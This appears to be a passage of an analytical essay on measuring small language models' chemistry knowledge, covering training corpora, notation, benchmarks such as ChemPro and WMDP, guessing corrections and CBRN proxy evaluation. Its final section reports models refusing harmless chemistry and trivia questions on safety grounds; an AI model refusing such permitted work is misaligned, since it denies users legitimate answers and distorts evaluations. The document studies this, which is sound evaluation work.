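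ChemPile shows how much chemistry people can collect when they try. Its 77 billion tokens made it the largest open, curated chemistry corpus that Mirza and colleagues knew of in 2025. That is 3.9% of what the smaller Gemma model read and 0.55% of what the larger one read. The total flatters the field, though, because little of it is prose:

| Part of ChemPile | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Table rows turned into text, some paired with images | 44.4 |
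| Computer code for chemistry | 18.0 |
| Papers and abstracts | 14.1 |
| Conversations, worked reasoning and image captions | 0.4 |
| Textbooks, lectures and practice problems | 0.13 |

Papers and teaching material together total about 14 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the smaller Gemma model's training text and 0.1% of the larger one's. The table rows hold many more facts, but each appears in only a few short texts, which makes them the hardest kind for a small model to learn.

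Teaching material is the easiest part to expand. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a collection of machine-written study material, contains about 19 billion tokens of school and college chemistry, nearly 150 times as much as ChemPile's teaching portion. This text repeats standard chemistry in many wordings, which should help a small model learn it. It can't add much about obscure compounds, because the model that generated it would have to have learned those facts first.

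### One molecule, many spellings

Chemists write the same molecule in several ways. Aspirin is a convenient example:

| Notation | Aspirin |
|---|---|
| Common names | aspirin, acetylsalicylic acid |
| Formula | C9H8O4 |
| IUPAC name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` |
| SMILES, starting from another atom | `O=C(O)C1=CC=CC=C1OC(C)=O` |

An IUPAC name describes a molecule's structure in words, following the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Benzoic acid is a ring of six carbon atoms with an acid group attached, and "2-acetyloxy" means that an acetyloxy group is attached at the neighbouring position on the ring.

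SMILES is a notation for writing a molecular drawing as a line of characters. Each letter is an atom, and the reader fills in the hydrogen atoms. An equals sign is a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and two matching digits mark the atoms that join to close a ring. The writer can begin at any atom, so one molecule has many correct SMILES strings. Other notations include SELFIES and InChI, and Mirza and colleagues report no consensus on which notation is best for training.

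For solids, chemists also use crystal files, which list the dimensions of the smallest repeating box in the crystal and the position of every atom in it. In the common form of aspirin, the box measures roughly 1.1 by 0.7 by 1.1 nanometres and holds four molecules. A crystal file is nearly all numbers, and a person could not work them out on paper from the formula.

The same compound appears on the web under several names and notations, which splits up the evidence about it. If one page gives a property of aspirin, another gives it for acetylsalicylic acid and a database row gives it beside a SMILES string, the model has seen the fact three times but may not have strengthened the same association each time. This matters little for aspirin, which is well known by its short name, but probably matters more for a compound mentioned only six times on the whole web, under three different names.

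### Do tokenizers cause the problem?

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. In 2024, Han, Tang and colleagues, in *ChemSafetyBench*, blamed it for part of the poor performance of the models of the time on questions about chemicals. They ran the names of substances through the tokenizers of several models and found that the pieces averaged only 4 to 6 characters. At that rate, the 23 characters of "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" become about five pieces. Exact cuts differ between tokenizers, but one might produce something like this:

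2- / acet / yloxy / benz / oic / acid

A chemist would split the name "acetyloxybenzoic acid" into "acetyl", "oxy" and "benzoic acid", which correspond to parts of the molecule. The tokenizer instead splits it into common strings of letters, so a model has to learn that "acet" followed by "yloxy" means an acetyl group attached through an oxygen atom.

Han and colleagues suggested a second cause, that systematic names and descriptions of properties are rare in pretraining data because much of this information sits in databases with restricted access. They did not count how often the names occur in any corpus. As a first check, they gave GPT-4o a search engine and Wikipedia. Its accuracy on a small sample improved, but it failed to finish more often.

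The evidence for the tokenizer explanation is weak. Chemical names are not split into unusually short pieces, since ordinary English also averages about four characters per token. A systematic name does take several tokens, while a common English word is usually one. The finding about search doesn't support the explanation either, because text from a search engine passes through the same tokenizer. If looking things up improves the answers, missing information was probably the larger problem.

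Later work confirms part of the explanation. Mirza and colleagues tested how well existing text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, reflect the similarity of molecules. The models did much better with IUPAC names than with SMILES, SELFIES or InChI, presumably because IUPAC names look more like the English the models were trained on. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, tested 38 open-weight models on 5,111 questions about molecular structure, such as how many rings a molecule has or which atoms belong to a certain group. When they rewrote a molecule's SMILES string in another valid form, accuracy fell for all of the ten best models. A model that had worked out the structure would be equally accurate with either form, so these models were relying partly on familiar strings of tokens.

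But the same experiments show that models can partly reason their way around fragmentation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B answered 27.2% of the questions correctly at its medium reasoning setting and 35.8% at the high setting, with the same tokenizer and parameters. The 120-billion-parameter version went from 26.5% to 47.5%. At the medium setting, the larger model did no better despite having six times the parameters. Smith and colleagues and Li found the opposite for rare facts, where size matters most. This contrast suggests that reading a structure is mainly a skill. Models still lack this skill to a surprising degree, given that free software answers every question exactly.

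### What a model can work out and what it has to store

Several parts of chemistry, including molecular structure and molar mass, follow from rules. Anyone who knows aspirin's formula, C₉H₈O₄, can calculate its molar mass by adding 9 × 12.011 for the carbon, 8 × 1.008 for the hydrogen and 4 × 15.999 for the oxygen, which gives 180.16 grams per mole. To do this, a model needs to have stored the three atomic weights, which appear in most chemistry textbooks. But no simple rule gives aspirin's melting point, about 135 °C, from its formula, so a model needs to have stored that number itself.

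| Kind of chemistry | Examples |
|---|---|
| Follows from rules | weights and concentrations, balanced equations, the rings and groups in a structure |
| Follows from patterns that have exceptions | trends across the periodic table, the usual product of a familiar type of reaction, whether a compound is likely to dissolve in water |
| Has to be stored | melting points, measured toxicity, yields, the solvent or catalyst that works best for a particular reaction, crystal dimensions, trade names |

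The middle row matters most to the argument. In principle, one could calculate from quantum mechanics whether a compound dissolves and how a reaction turns out, but a language model can't do that calculation in its answer, and chemists often rely on experiment instead. Bartmann and colleagues left solubility, biological activity and reaction outcomes out of their test because no exact rule-based method could supply the correct answers. A model can make an educated guess about these from general patterns, but it needs stored results to know where the patterns fail.

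The division also helps explain why *ChemEval* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that general models such as GPT-4 were good at extracting information from chemistry papers but weak at tasks that required an understanding of molecules. Extraction only requires reading, because the passage supplies the facts. The molecular tasks required both rules the models applied badly and facts they didn't have.

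If Li's results carry over, small models should catch up in chemistry on the first row of the table, to some extent on the second, and hardly at all on the third.

### Chemistry beside other technical fields

Qin and colleagues sorted their scientific papers by field. The counts include the rewritten versions, which are longer than the originals, so the comparison between fields matters more than the totals.

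| Field | Tokens from papers (billions) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 255 |
| Biology | 58 |
| Physics | 57 |
| Computer science | 50 |
| Chemistry | 42.9 |

Chemistry has the least text of the five subjects, but still about three quarters as much as biology and nearly as much as computer science. Its share of the books is smaller, at 7.1 billion of about 250 billion tokens. The teaching material in QVAC Genesis III follows the same order, with 28 billion tokens of biology, about 21 billion of physics and 19 billion of chemistry. Under Smith and colleagues' formula, a difference of this size hardly changes the expected recall.

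Biology also benefits from its heavy overlap with medicine, which its own row does not show. Health is one of the larger topics on the ordinary web, at 6.5% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, and pages about illness expose a model to a good deal of basic biology. Chemistry has no related popular topic of that size, although pages about cooking, cleaning products and medicines include some chemistry.

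Like chemistry, materials science depends on databases and crystal files, but evidence conflicts on how much text covers it. *SciReasoner* (2025), which describes a model for several sciences, lists 50 billion tokens of chemistry in the model's training data and only 5 billion of materials science text, much of which a language model had to write from database entries. But *ScienceMeter* (2025) counted how often each field's characteristic tokens occur in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and found an average of 40 million occurrences per token for materials science, compared with 33 million for computer science and 31 million for biology. That count is a weak measure of knowledge because some of the tokens are common in every kind of text, such as "Use", "Page" and "update" on the political science list.

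None of these breakdowns counts nuclear engineering separately. It is a small field, and much of its detailed material consists of technical reports, plant documents and data that companies or governments control. Its coverage is probably thinner than chemistry's, but this is a guess.

Software is much better represented in training data than chemistry. Computing and software account for about 7.5% of web pages by Essential-Web's subject labels, and model developers add source code to that. Qin and colleagues included 598 billion tokens of code in the data for their base models. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), code made up 23% of the model's first 6.2 trillion training tokens and 42% of the next 2.8 trillion. That comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the size of ChemPile.

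Developers can do this because code is already text, so no drawings are lost when a program copies a source file. Millions of projects are public, often with documentation and a record of the discussions about each change. A computer can also run generated code and check the result, so training can use machine-written examples with some confidence that they work. Qin and colleagues' code included 171 billion tokens of such examples. The closest equivalent in chemistry is a rule-based checker like Bartmann and colleagues', which they suggest as a source of training feedback. It covers only the first row of the table above, since checking a new melting point takes a laboratory.

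Software security is easier to learn from web text than chemistry. Its specialist literature is modest in size, but vulnerability notices, patches and the vulnerable programs themselves are mostly public, and much of the work consists of reading code closely. A small model can become useful in security largely through training that its developer intended for programming, so a gap in its chemistry knowledge is no reason to expect a gap in security.

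### Where the shortage is real

The case that web text contains unusually little chemistry for a science is weak. Web text has little chemistry compared with entertainment or politics, but the same is true of every science. Chemistry has somewhat less literature than biology or physics, and its papers are about as accessible as those in other fields. Developers also adjust the mix of topics in training data. In Wettig and colleagues' comparison, an educational filter nearly quadrupled the share of science. When they searched for the mix that would do best on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the share of science and technology rose from 4% to 26%.

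The evidence for a shortage is stronger for individual facts. Chemistry has a huge number of compounds, each with its own measurements, and most compounds appear in only a few papers or one database, under varying names. Filtering the training data or raising chemistry's share of it can show a model the same pages more often, but Wettig and colleagues had to limit how much they increased any topic's share to avoid running out of documents. A developer who wants a small model to learn rare chemical facts has to convert the databases into training text and repeat that text many times, which general-purpose developers have little reason to do.

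Small models can learn famous facts because many texts state them. Google reports that the base version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 65.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of ordinary trivia. The chat version correctly answered 4.0% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen for their difficulty. The two tests used different set-ups, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Much of school chemistry, such as the boiling point of water and the composition of table salt, is common knowledge like the facts in TriviaQA.

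Newspapers, encyclopaedias, school history books and treaty documents have covered the chemical weapons of the First World War and the best-known industrial accidents for decades. Most of these texts would count as history, politics or news in a topic breakdown, so training data with little chemistry can still include them. A small model that fails a chemistry test may still name the substances and describe what happened, fluently and mostly correctly, but this is not evidence that it knows any practical chemistry.

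## Measuring the gap with tests

To measure a small model's domain gap in chemistry, a tester needs four scores: the small model's and a larger model's, each in chemistry and in general knowledge. The tester has to choose a general test, a chemistry test, a larger model and a question format. To assess misuse risk, the tester also needs a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge related to hazardous knowledge. These choices can reverse the result. In one example below, the same small model appears 10 points weak in science compared with one larger model and 14 points strong compared with another.

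### The general test

The general test shows what score to expect from a model of that size, so ideally it differs from the chemistry test only in subject. If the chemistry questions need calculation and the general ones ask for names and dates, part of the measured gap will come from the model's arithmetic rather than its knowledge of chemistry.

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, is a common choice of baseline. Like most chemistry tests, it mixes recall with reasoning. But chemistry is one of its 14 subjects, and a tester should remove those questions, because otherwise a weakness in chemistry also lowers the baseline and makes the gap look smaller than it is. SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which Gemma 3 did badly, comes closer to measuring stored knowledge alone, but a tester who uses it has to find or write chemistry questions of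 the same kind.

The two tests should also be about equally hard. If both models score near 100%, or both score near chance, the test can't show a difference between them.

### The chemistry test

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) describes ChemBench, the best-known chemistry benchmark, which has more than 2,700 questions with answers. Each question is labelled by topic, difficulty and the skill it needs: knowledge, reasoning, calculation or intuition. Nineteen chemists also answered questions from a smaller set of 251. The best models scored higher on average than the best chemist, although they failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a news item on the preprint, reported that models led in every topic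 area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning.

Those results are now dated, since the paper was submitted to the journal in April 2024. The human scores are also only a rough comparison. In the example that Mirza and colleagues show, a chemist sees a drawing of a molecule and has to say how many signals its spectrum contains, while a model gets the same molecule as a SMILES string. The question labels are still useful for measuring a domain gap, because a tester can keep the knowledge questions and drop the calculations, which removes some of the arithmetic from the score.

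*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tests school chemistry with roughly 4,100 questions across four subfields (biochemistry, inorganic, organic and physical chemistry) and four levels of difficulty. The easy questions come from the web, the medium ones from Indian school textbooks for grades 9–10, and the challenging ones from textbooks for grades 11–12. The difficult ones, over half of the total, come from JEE Main, an Indian entrance examination for engineering colleges. Some questions are multiple choice and others ask for a number. Under the looser of two scoring rules, a number counts as correct if it is within about 10% of the answer.

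Small models do well on the easy and medium levels. The best model with about 7 billion parameters answered 92% of the easy multiple-choice questions and 94% of the medium ones, compared with 97% and 99% for the best model with about 70 billion. This fits the argument that school chemistry is common knowledge. On the difficult level, the smaller model scored 58% and the larger one 71%. The examination follows the same syllabus as the textbooks, so Baranwal and Vyas attribute the drop to the way it combines steps. If they are right, the difficult level mostly measures reasoning, and a low score there is weak evidence of missing facts.

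The average scores on the difficult multiple-choice questions show why a low score in one subject is not a gap:

| Average score (%), difficult level | Biochemistry | Inorganic | Organic | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 billion parameters | 62 | 47 | 42 | 48 |
| About 10 billion | 68 | 55 | 49 | 56 |
| About 14 billion | 70 | 59 | 51 | 61 |
| About 32 billion | 73 | 61 | 53 | 67 |
| 70 billion or more | 77 | 63 | 54 | 61 |
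| Shortfall of the smallest against the largest | 15 | 16 | 12 | 13 |

The smallest models score 20 points lower in organic chemistry than in biochemistry, and the largest models show roughly the same difference. The smallest models trail the largest by 12 to 16 points in every subfield. Scores varied so much between models of the same size that differences of 3 or 4 points in the bottom row are too small to be meaningful. Within school chemistry, no subfield seems to be especially hard for small models.

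ChemPro has some weaknesses that a tester should know about before relying on it.

- **The models are not typical.** Baranwal and Vyas chose 40 open models from the top of a public leaderboard, and many of them are blends or fine-tuned versions of other models. The best 14-billion model scored 74% on the difficult level, more than the best with 32 or 70 billion. It is a variant of Phi-4, which Microsoft trained partly on machine-written teaching text.
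- **Some scores are too low to be true.** Baranwal and Vyas later added seven more models. One of them, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 81% on the easy level and 14% on the difficult one, although guessing among four options gives 25%. All seven scored between 39% and 52% on the medium level, where the best of the earlier 7-billion models had scored 94%. Baranwal and Vyas take these results as confirmation of their findings. A fault in the set-up seems more likely, such as answers that the software cut off or misread.
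- **The answer key has errors.** One of the four published examples of a model's mistakes asks how many moles of electrons there are in two moles of fluoride ions. The key gives 2, but a fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the answer is 20. (The model was wrong too.)

GPQA consists of four-option questions that specialists wrote for people with graduate training. Developers usually report results on its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, which has 93 questions on chemistry, 86 on physics and 19 on biology. They could publish a score for each subject, but developers of small models tend to publish only the total. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 58.6%, or 116 of 198 correct, for E4B, a version with about 4.5 billion effective parameters (8 billion with its lookup tables). That total is compatible with almost any chemistry score, from 11 of the 93 questions (12%), if the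 model answered every physics and biology question correctly, to all 93.

Since the model is open-weight, anyone can run it on the 93 chemistry questions alone. But with so few questions, the score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and a score on the 19 biology questions is uncertain by about 11. A tester would need more questions to measure a 10-point gap between subjects.

### The proxy benchmark

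The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the usual proxy benchmark for knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. More than twenty universities, consultancies and companies wrote it and removed sensitive information before publishing it in 2024. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. Amazon reports its Nova models' scores on both subjects in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). These scores are useful for practising the arithmetic.

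| Model | Chemistry | Biology | Chemistry, corrected for guessing | Biology, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 Pro | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Nova Premier | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 0.71 | about 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Amazon places Premier in a larger tier than the newer Lite and uses it as a teacher for distillation, but it does not disclose the size of any of these models. The scores therefore illustrate the method and do not show what a model of a given size knows.

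**Correcting for guessing.** Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random among four options. Its score will be k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Lite's corrected score is (0.71 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.61 in chemistry and 0.76 in biology. The difference between the subjects grows from 11 points to 15, because guessing helps more where a model knows less. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two options gets half of such questions right, which the formula counts as knowing a third of them.

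**Sampling error.** The 408 chemistry questions are a sample of all the questions the writers could have asked. On a different set of 408 equally hard questions, the same model would score a little higher or lower. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of questions. For Lite it is √(0.71 × 0.29/408) = 0.022, or 2.2 points, in chemistry and 1.1 points in biology. Correcting for guessing divides the score by 0.75, which makes the errors a third larger.

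Lite leads Premier by 5 points in chemistry. Premier's standard error is 2.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.3²) = 3.2 points. The lead is about 1.5 standard errors, and the 95% range for the true difference runs from about −1 to +11. Lite may well know more of this chemistry than Premier, but these scores don't establish it. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes about 1,350 questions, over three times as many as WMDP has for chemistry.

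The reports give only totals, but per-question results would make the comparison sharper because both models answered the same questions. The lead of about 20 questions would be clearly more than noise if there were fewer than about 100 questions that only one model got right.

Lite's score also has a slight advantage because Amazon reports the best result from its three reasoning modes (low, medium and high), which favours whichever mode was luckiest. On Amazon's own test of recognising chemicals from drawings, Lite scored between Premier and Pro. Its lead over Nova 1.0 Pro on WMDP chemistry is probably real, though, at 8 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

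Lite scores 0.71 in chemistry and 0.82 in biology, but the chemistry questions may just be harder, so these scores do not show that it knows less chemistry than biology. All three models score 11 to 19 points lower in chemistry, which is consistent with harder questions.

With Premier in the role of the larger model and biology standing in for general knowledge, Lite's domain gap is

(66 − 71) − (84 − 82) = −5 − 2 = −7 points

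The gap is −7, so relative to Premier, Lite is stronger in chemistry than in biology, even though its raw chemistry score is 11 points lower. The combined error of the four scores used to calculate the gap is about 3.6 points, so the gap is only just distinguishable from zero. Biology is also a poor substitute for general knowledge when assessing CBRN risks, because both subjects are in question. If a developer filtered out both, the model would score low in each and show no gap.

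### The larger model

The Gemma family shows how much the measured gap depends on the comparison model. The scores come from the Gemma 4 report and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). GPQA Diamond serves as a proxy for chemistry here because nearly half of its questions are about chemistry.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU-Pro (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
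| Gemma 3 | 4 | 43.6 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 60.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 67.5 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 effective | 60.0 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 effective | 69.4 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 12 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 85.2 | 84.3 |

Scores at a given size have risen very fast. Gemma 4 E4B beats the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 16 points on GPQA with about a sixth of the parameters, or a third if its lookup tables are counted. The gap is more than three standard errors, so noise does not explain it. The 2.3-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

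But Gemma 4's scores come from a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Gemma 4 model card from Google DeepMind marks the Gemma 3 scores as "no think", which means the older model answered directly. Some of the 16-point lead must come from this difference. The lead on MMLU-Pro is only 2 points, and neither test shows whether the newer model has stored more facts. Li's results on obscure facts suggest that it probably has not.

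E4B's measured domain gap in science depends on which larger model it is compared with. E4B trails the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 by 25.7 points on GPQA and 15.8 on MMLU-Pro, a gap of about +10 points. It leads the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 16.2 points on GPQA and about 2 on MMLU-Pro, a gap of about −14. E4B therefore looks weak in science in the first comparison and unusually strong in the second. Only the first comparison is fair, because both Gemma 4 models belong to the same generation and reason before answering.

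Differences in percentage points can mislead even between models of the same generation. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 11.6 points below the 27-billion-parameter version on GPQA and 23.9 points below it on MMLU-Pro, which makes a gap of −12. That looks like the opposite of the Gemma 4 result, but the small model's GPQA score of 30.8% is close to the 25% it would get by guessing, so it could not trail by much more. The formula of Smith and colleagues suggests that odds, calculated after correcting the scores for guessing, are a fairer scale. The larger Gemma 3 then has odds 3.6 times as high on GPQA and 3.0 times as high on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma 4 the factors are 4.7 and 2.6. On this scale, the small models in both generations trail by more on the science test than on the general one, although the Gemma 3 difference is far too noisy to rely on and the Gemma 4 difference is borderline.

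A sensible choice for comparison is a larger model from the same family and generation, with a published parameter count and the same reasoning setting. A second comparison with another developer's model is also useful, because models in the same family usually share training data. If a developer removed chemistry from the data for the whole family, the larger model would lack that knowledge too, and comparing it with the small model would not reveal the gap.

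### Multiple choice or free answers

The test format can hide most of a gap in stored knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 67.5%, only 11.6 points behind Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of Google's large closed models at the time. On SimpleQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself, Gemma scores 10.0% and Gemini 44.3%, a gap of 34.3 points. Multiple-choice options cue facts a model could not have recalled alone, and they let it rule out wrong answers.

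Multiple-choice questions can also give away their answers. The correct option may be the longest, because the writer made it precise, or the only one that doesn't look odd next to the others. Models also tend to favour certain positions, such as the first option. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google addressed this by shuffling the options, running each benchmark 100 times and reporting the average. Shuffling doesn't help when the wording reveals the correct option.

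*Deep Ignorance* (2025) introduced two stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions for an experiment on removing dangerous subjects from training data, where a few points scored without real knowledge would have made the result unreliable. The robust version leaves out the questions that models could answer from the options alone, about a third of the total, which leaves 868. The fill-in version has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most likely one. This prevents the model from comparing or eliminating options, though guessing still scores 25%.

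In the worst case, a model would know no biology but exploit every question that can be answered from its options alone. It would get those questions right, about 32% of the test, and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of 49%. After the correction for guessing, it would appear to know 32% of the answers. Small models probably exploit fewer shortcuts than larger ones, and if so, the original test overstates the difference in knowledge between them. Both stricter versions cover only biology, so anyone using WMDP chemistry should at least repeat the test with only the answer options shown and see how far above 25% the model still scores.

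**Leakage.** A model may have memorised the answers to test questions that were in its training data. WMDP has been public since 2024, and past examination papers like those in ChemPro have been online for years, often with worked solutions. Baranwal and Vyas looked for signs of memorisation, for example by cutting questions short and checking whether a model could complete them. They found possible exposure for about 8% of the questions, but they checked only GPT-4o, so the figure may differ for other models. Google DeepMind filters known test questions out of Gemma's training data, but the Gemma 3 report warns that some risk of contamination always remains. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions or changing the numbers in old ones.

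Some newer tests use select-all-that-apply questions, which make guessing almost useless without requiring free-form answers. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so a random guess succeeds at most 7% of the time.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies three tests of this kind to 13 open models, ranging from Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer to models with more than a trillion parameters. On one test, 200 questions about routine laboratory biology, the models scored between 43.2% and 59.3%. According to the test's makers, the median expert biologist scored below 33% on questions in their own specialism. Muse Glimmer must therefore have scored at least ten points above the median expert and at most 16 points below the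 best model. On a harder test about laboratory work with human pathogens, every model scored at least 48%, against 31% for the experts. A small model can evidently answer difficult questions about laboratory biology better than most specialists do, whatever its domain gap may be.

Questions with free-form answers come closest to what a person would ask a model, but someone has to grade the answers. For the 96 questions in Reflection AI's fourth biology test, a jury of three language models compared each answer with an expert's explanation and marking guide, and such a jury can make mistakes. Free-form answers also make refusals visible. Reflection AI's own 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, scored 37.9% overall and 39.8% when the 4.9% of questions it declined to answer were excluded. On the select-all tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that refuses can appear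 to lack knowledge. Separating missing knowledge from refusals and weak reasoning takes more than choosing a test format.

A score on a 96-question test has a standard error of about 5 points. Reflection AI ran every test three times, which reduces the random variation in a model's answers but not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. Beam ranked eighth of 13 models, but the models just above and below it were less than half a point away, so its exact rank means little.

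Short free-response questions with a single correct answer are probably the best way to measure a knowledge gap in chemistry. A computer can check a melting point or a name, and the model can't use listed options to find the answer. Multiple-choice tests are still useful for comparison with published scores, if evaluators correct for guessing and remove questions the model can answer through shortcuts.

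### Is proxy knowledge necessary for harm?

Google argues in its report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the information in multiple-choice questions like WMDP's is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. If that is right, a small model that does badly on WMDP even after these corrections is less likely to be able to help. A model that does well needs further testing to find out whether it is dangerous.

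The evidence supports the claim that such knowledge is not sufficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored its predecessors on all the benchmarks, including in biology and chemistry. When experts asked it open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they found some answers precise and potentially actionable. But the model did not consistently help with all the steps where people get stuck, and Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold for serious concern. Outside reviewers of Nova Premier reached a similar conclusion for biology. Three specialists scored its answers, and the 78 it gave directly averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. The reviewers also described the ability as necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold.

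The claim that this knowledge is necessary is much less well supported, but it matters more for small models because a low score would be reassuring only if the claim were true.

WMDP tests knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, not the hazardous knowledge itself, so it can miss differences that matter. Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite tie at about 0.82 on WMDP biology. On ProtocolQA, a 108-question test that asks for the correction to a faulty laboratory procedure, Pro scores 0.34 and Lite 0.49. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, Pro scores 0.15 and Lite 0.29. If practical ability can differ this much between models with the same WMDP score, WMDP is a poor measure of it. Both models have high WMDP scores, and the relationship may be tighter among models that know very little, but that would need checking. Amazon's reports don't include the same comparison for chemistry.

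A second difficulty is that a misuser may get the facts elsewhere and use the model only for planning or fixing mistakes. Studies with human participants, like the one Amazon commissioned for Nova 2.0 Lite, can test whether people with a poorly informed model do any better than people without one.

It is also unclear how low a score has to be to suggest that a model is harmless. In the report on Nova Premier, Krishna and colleagues say the best models typically score between 40% and 90% on tests of hazardous knowledge, depending on the subject and difficulty. That range is too wide to separate a worrying model from a harmless one. Setting a threshold would require knowing what people can do with models at different scores, and no published study shows this for chemistry.

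Google DeepMind has already used the argument for a small open-weight model. The Gemma 3 report says that the models' knowledge "is low" in the domains tested, based on multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics and a separate test on chemical hazards. It gives no scores, no comparison with a larger model and no figure for how often the models refused. It also gives a different reason for considering the release safe: larger and more powerful open models were already available. An outsider can't tell whether the low results reflect a domain gap, the general weakness of a model that scored 42% on GPQA, or neither.

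The verdict applied only to Gemma 3. Gemma 4 scored twice as high on GPQA at about the same size, but its report includes no WMDP scores. The increase may come entirely from better reasoning, not more stored knowledge, but readers of the two reports can't tell without running the tests.

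## Telling missing knowledge from refusals and weak reasoning

A low chemistry score is good evidence that a model lacks knowledge only if nothing else explains the score. The model may have declined to answer, made a calculation error, or answered in a format the scoring software could not read. These causes leave different patterns in the answers, and an assessor can distinguish most of them with a few extra runs that take little compute.

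| Cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty prompt or scoring | Rambling or oddly formatted answers, scores below chance | Read some answers; put worked examples in the prompt |
| Declining to answer | Unanswered questions, often bunched in a few topics | Count them apart from errors; ask harmless questions of matched difficulty |
| Weak arithmetic | Right method, wrong number | Supply a calculator |
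| Weak reasoning | Single facts right, combinations wrong | Allow longer reasoning |
| Fact stored but not recalled | Wrong when asked directly, right in the original context | Allow longer reasoning; give the source text up to the answer |
| Fact missing | Fluent wrong answers however the question comes | None of the above helps |

### Faults in the test

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested several versions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 498 MMLU questions. The original model scored 54.2%, and software could extract all 498 of its answers. After fine-tuning on trivia answers with randomly shuffled confidence ratings, the model wrote long explanations instead, and the software could extract only 66 answers. Cacioli reports 56.1% accuracy for this version, which must refer only to those 66. Counting the rest as wrong would lower the score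 to about 7%, even though the model may not have forgotten anything.

Another version, fine-tuned with meaningful confidence ratings, scored 77.4%, although its training included no MMLU questions. One of Cacioli's explanations is that the new answer format drew out knowledge the original model already had. The result needs replication, but it suggests that format alone might move a small model's score by 20 points. Two or three worked examples in the prompt show the model the expected answer format, and they should not contain any fact that the test asks for. Rewording the questions seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to the source text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference.

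### When refusals look like ignorance

A model may decline a question because its developer trained it to avoid the topic, or because it learned to say "I don't know" when unsure. If the scorer counts every unanswered question as an error, both look like missing knowledge.

Refusals can lower a model's score a lot. On Li's test of obscure facts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. At the fifth of the seven levels of obscurity, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Li attributes most of the difference to safety training, which is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows what Sonnet 4 would have answered if it had not declined. The test asks about harmless facts, such as the founding year of a museum, so the newer model was probably less willing to guess.

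Models also refuse harmless chemistry questions on safety grounds. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 13 models 800 questions about the structure and properties of single molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. Claude Fable 5, a large closed model, refused 75 of them at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 87.5% with refusals counted as errors and would have scored about 97% if it had answered all 75 correctly, so its true ability lies somewhere between the two. Most of the refusals concerned biologics, a group of large molecules that includes many protein drugs. The model scored 60% on biologics, against 99% on the easiest molecules, and a tester who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that it knew little about biologics.

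When a model refuses some questions, it is safer to report its score as a range, counting refusals as wrong for the lower end and right for the upper end. The common practice of leaving refused questions out of the total assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest.

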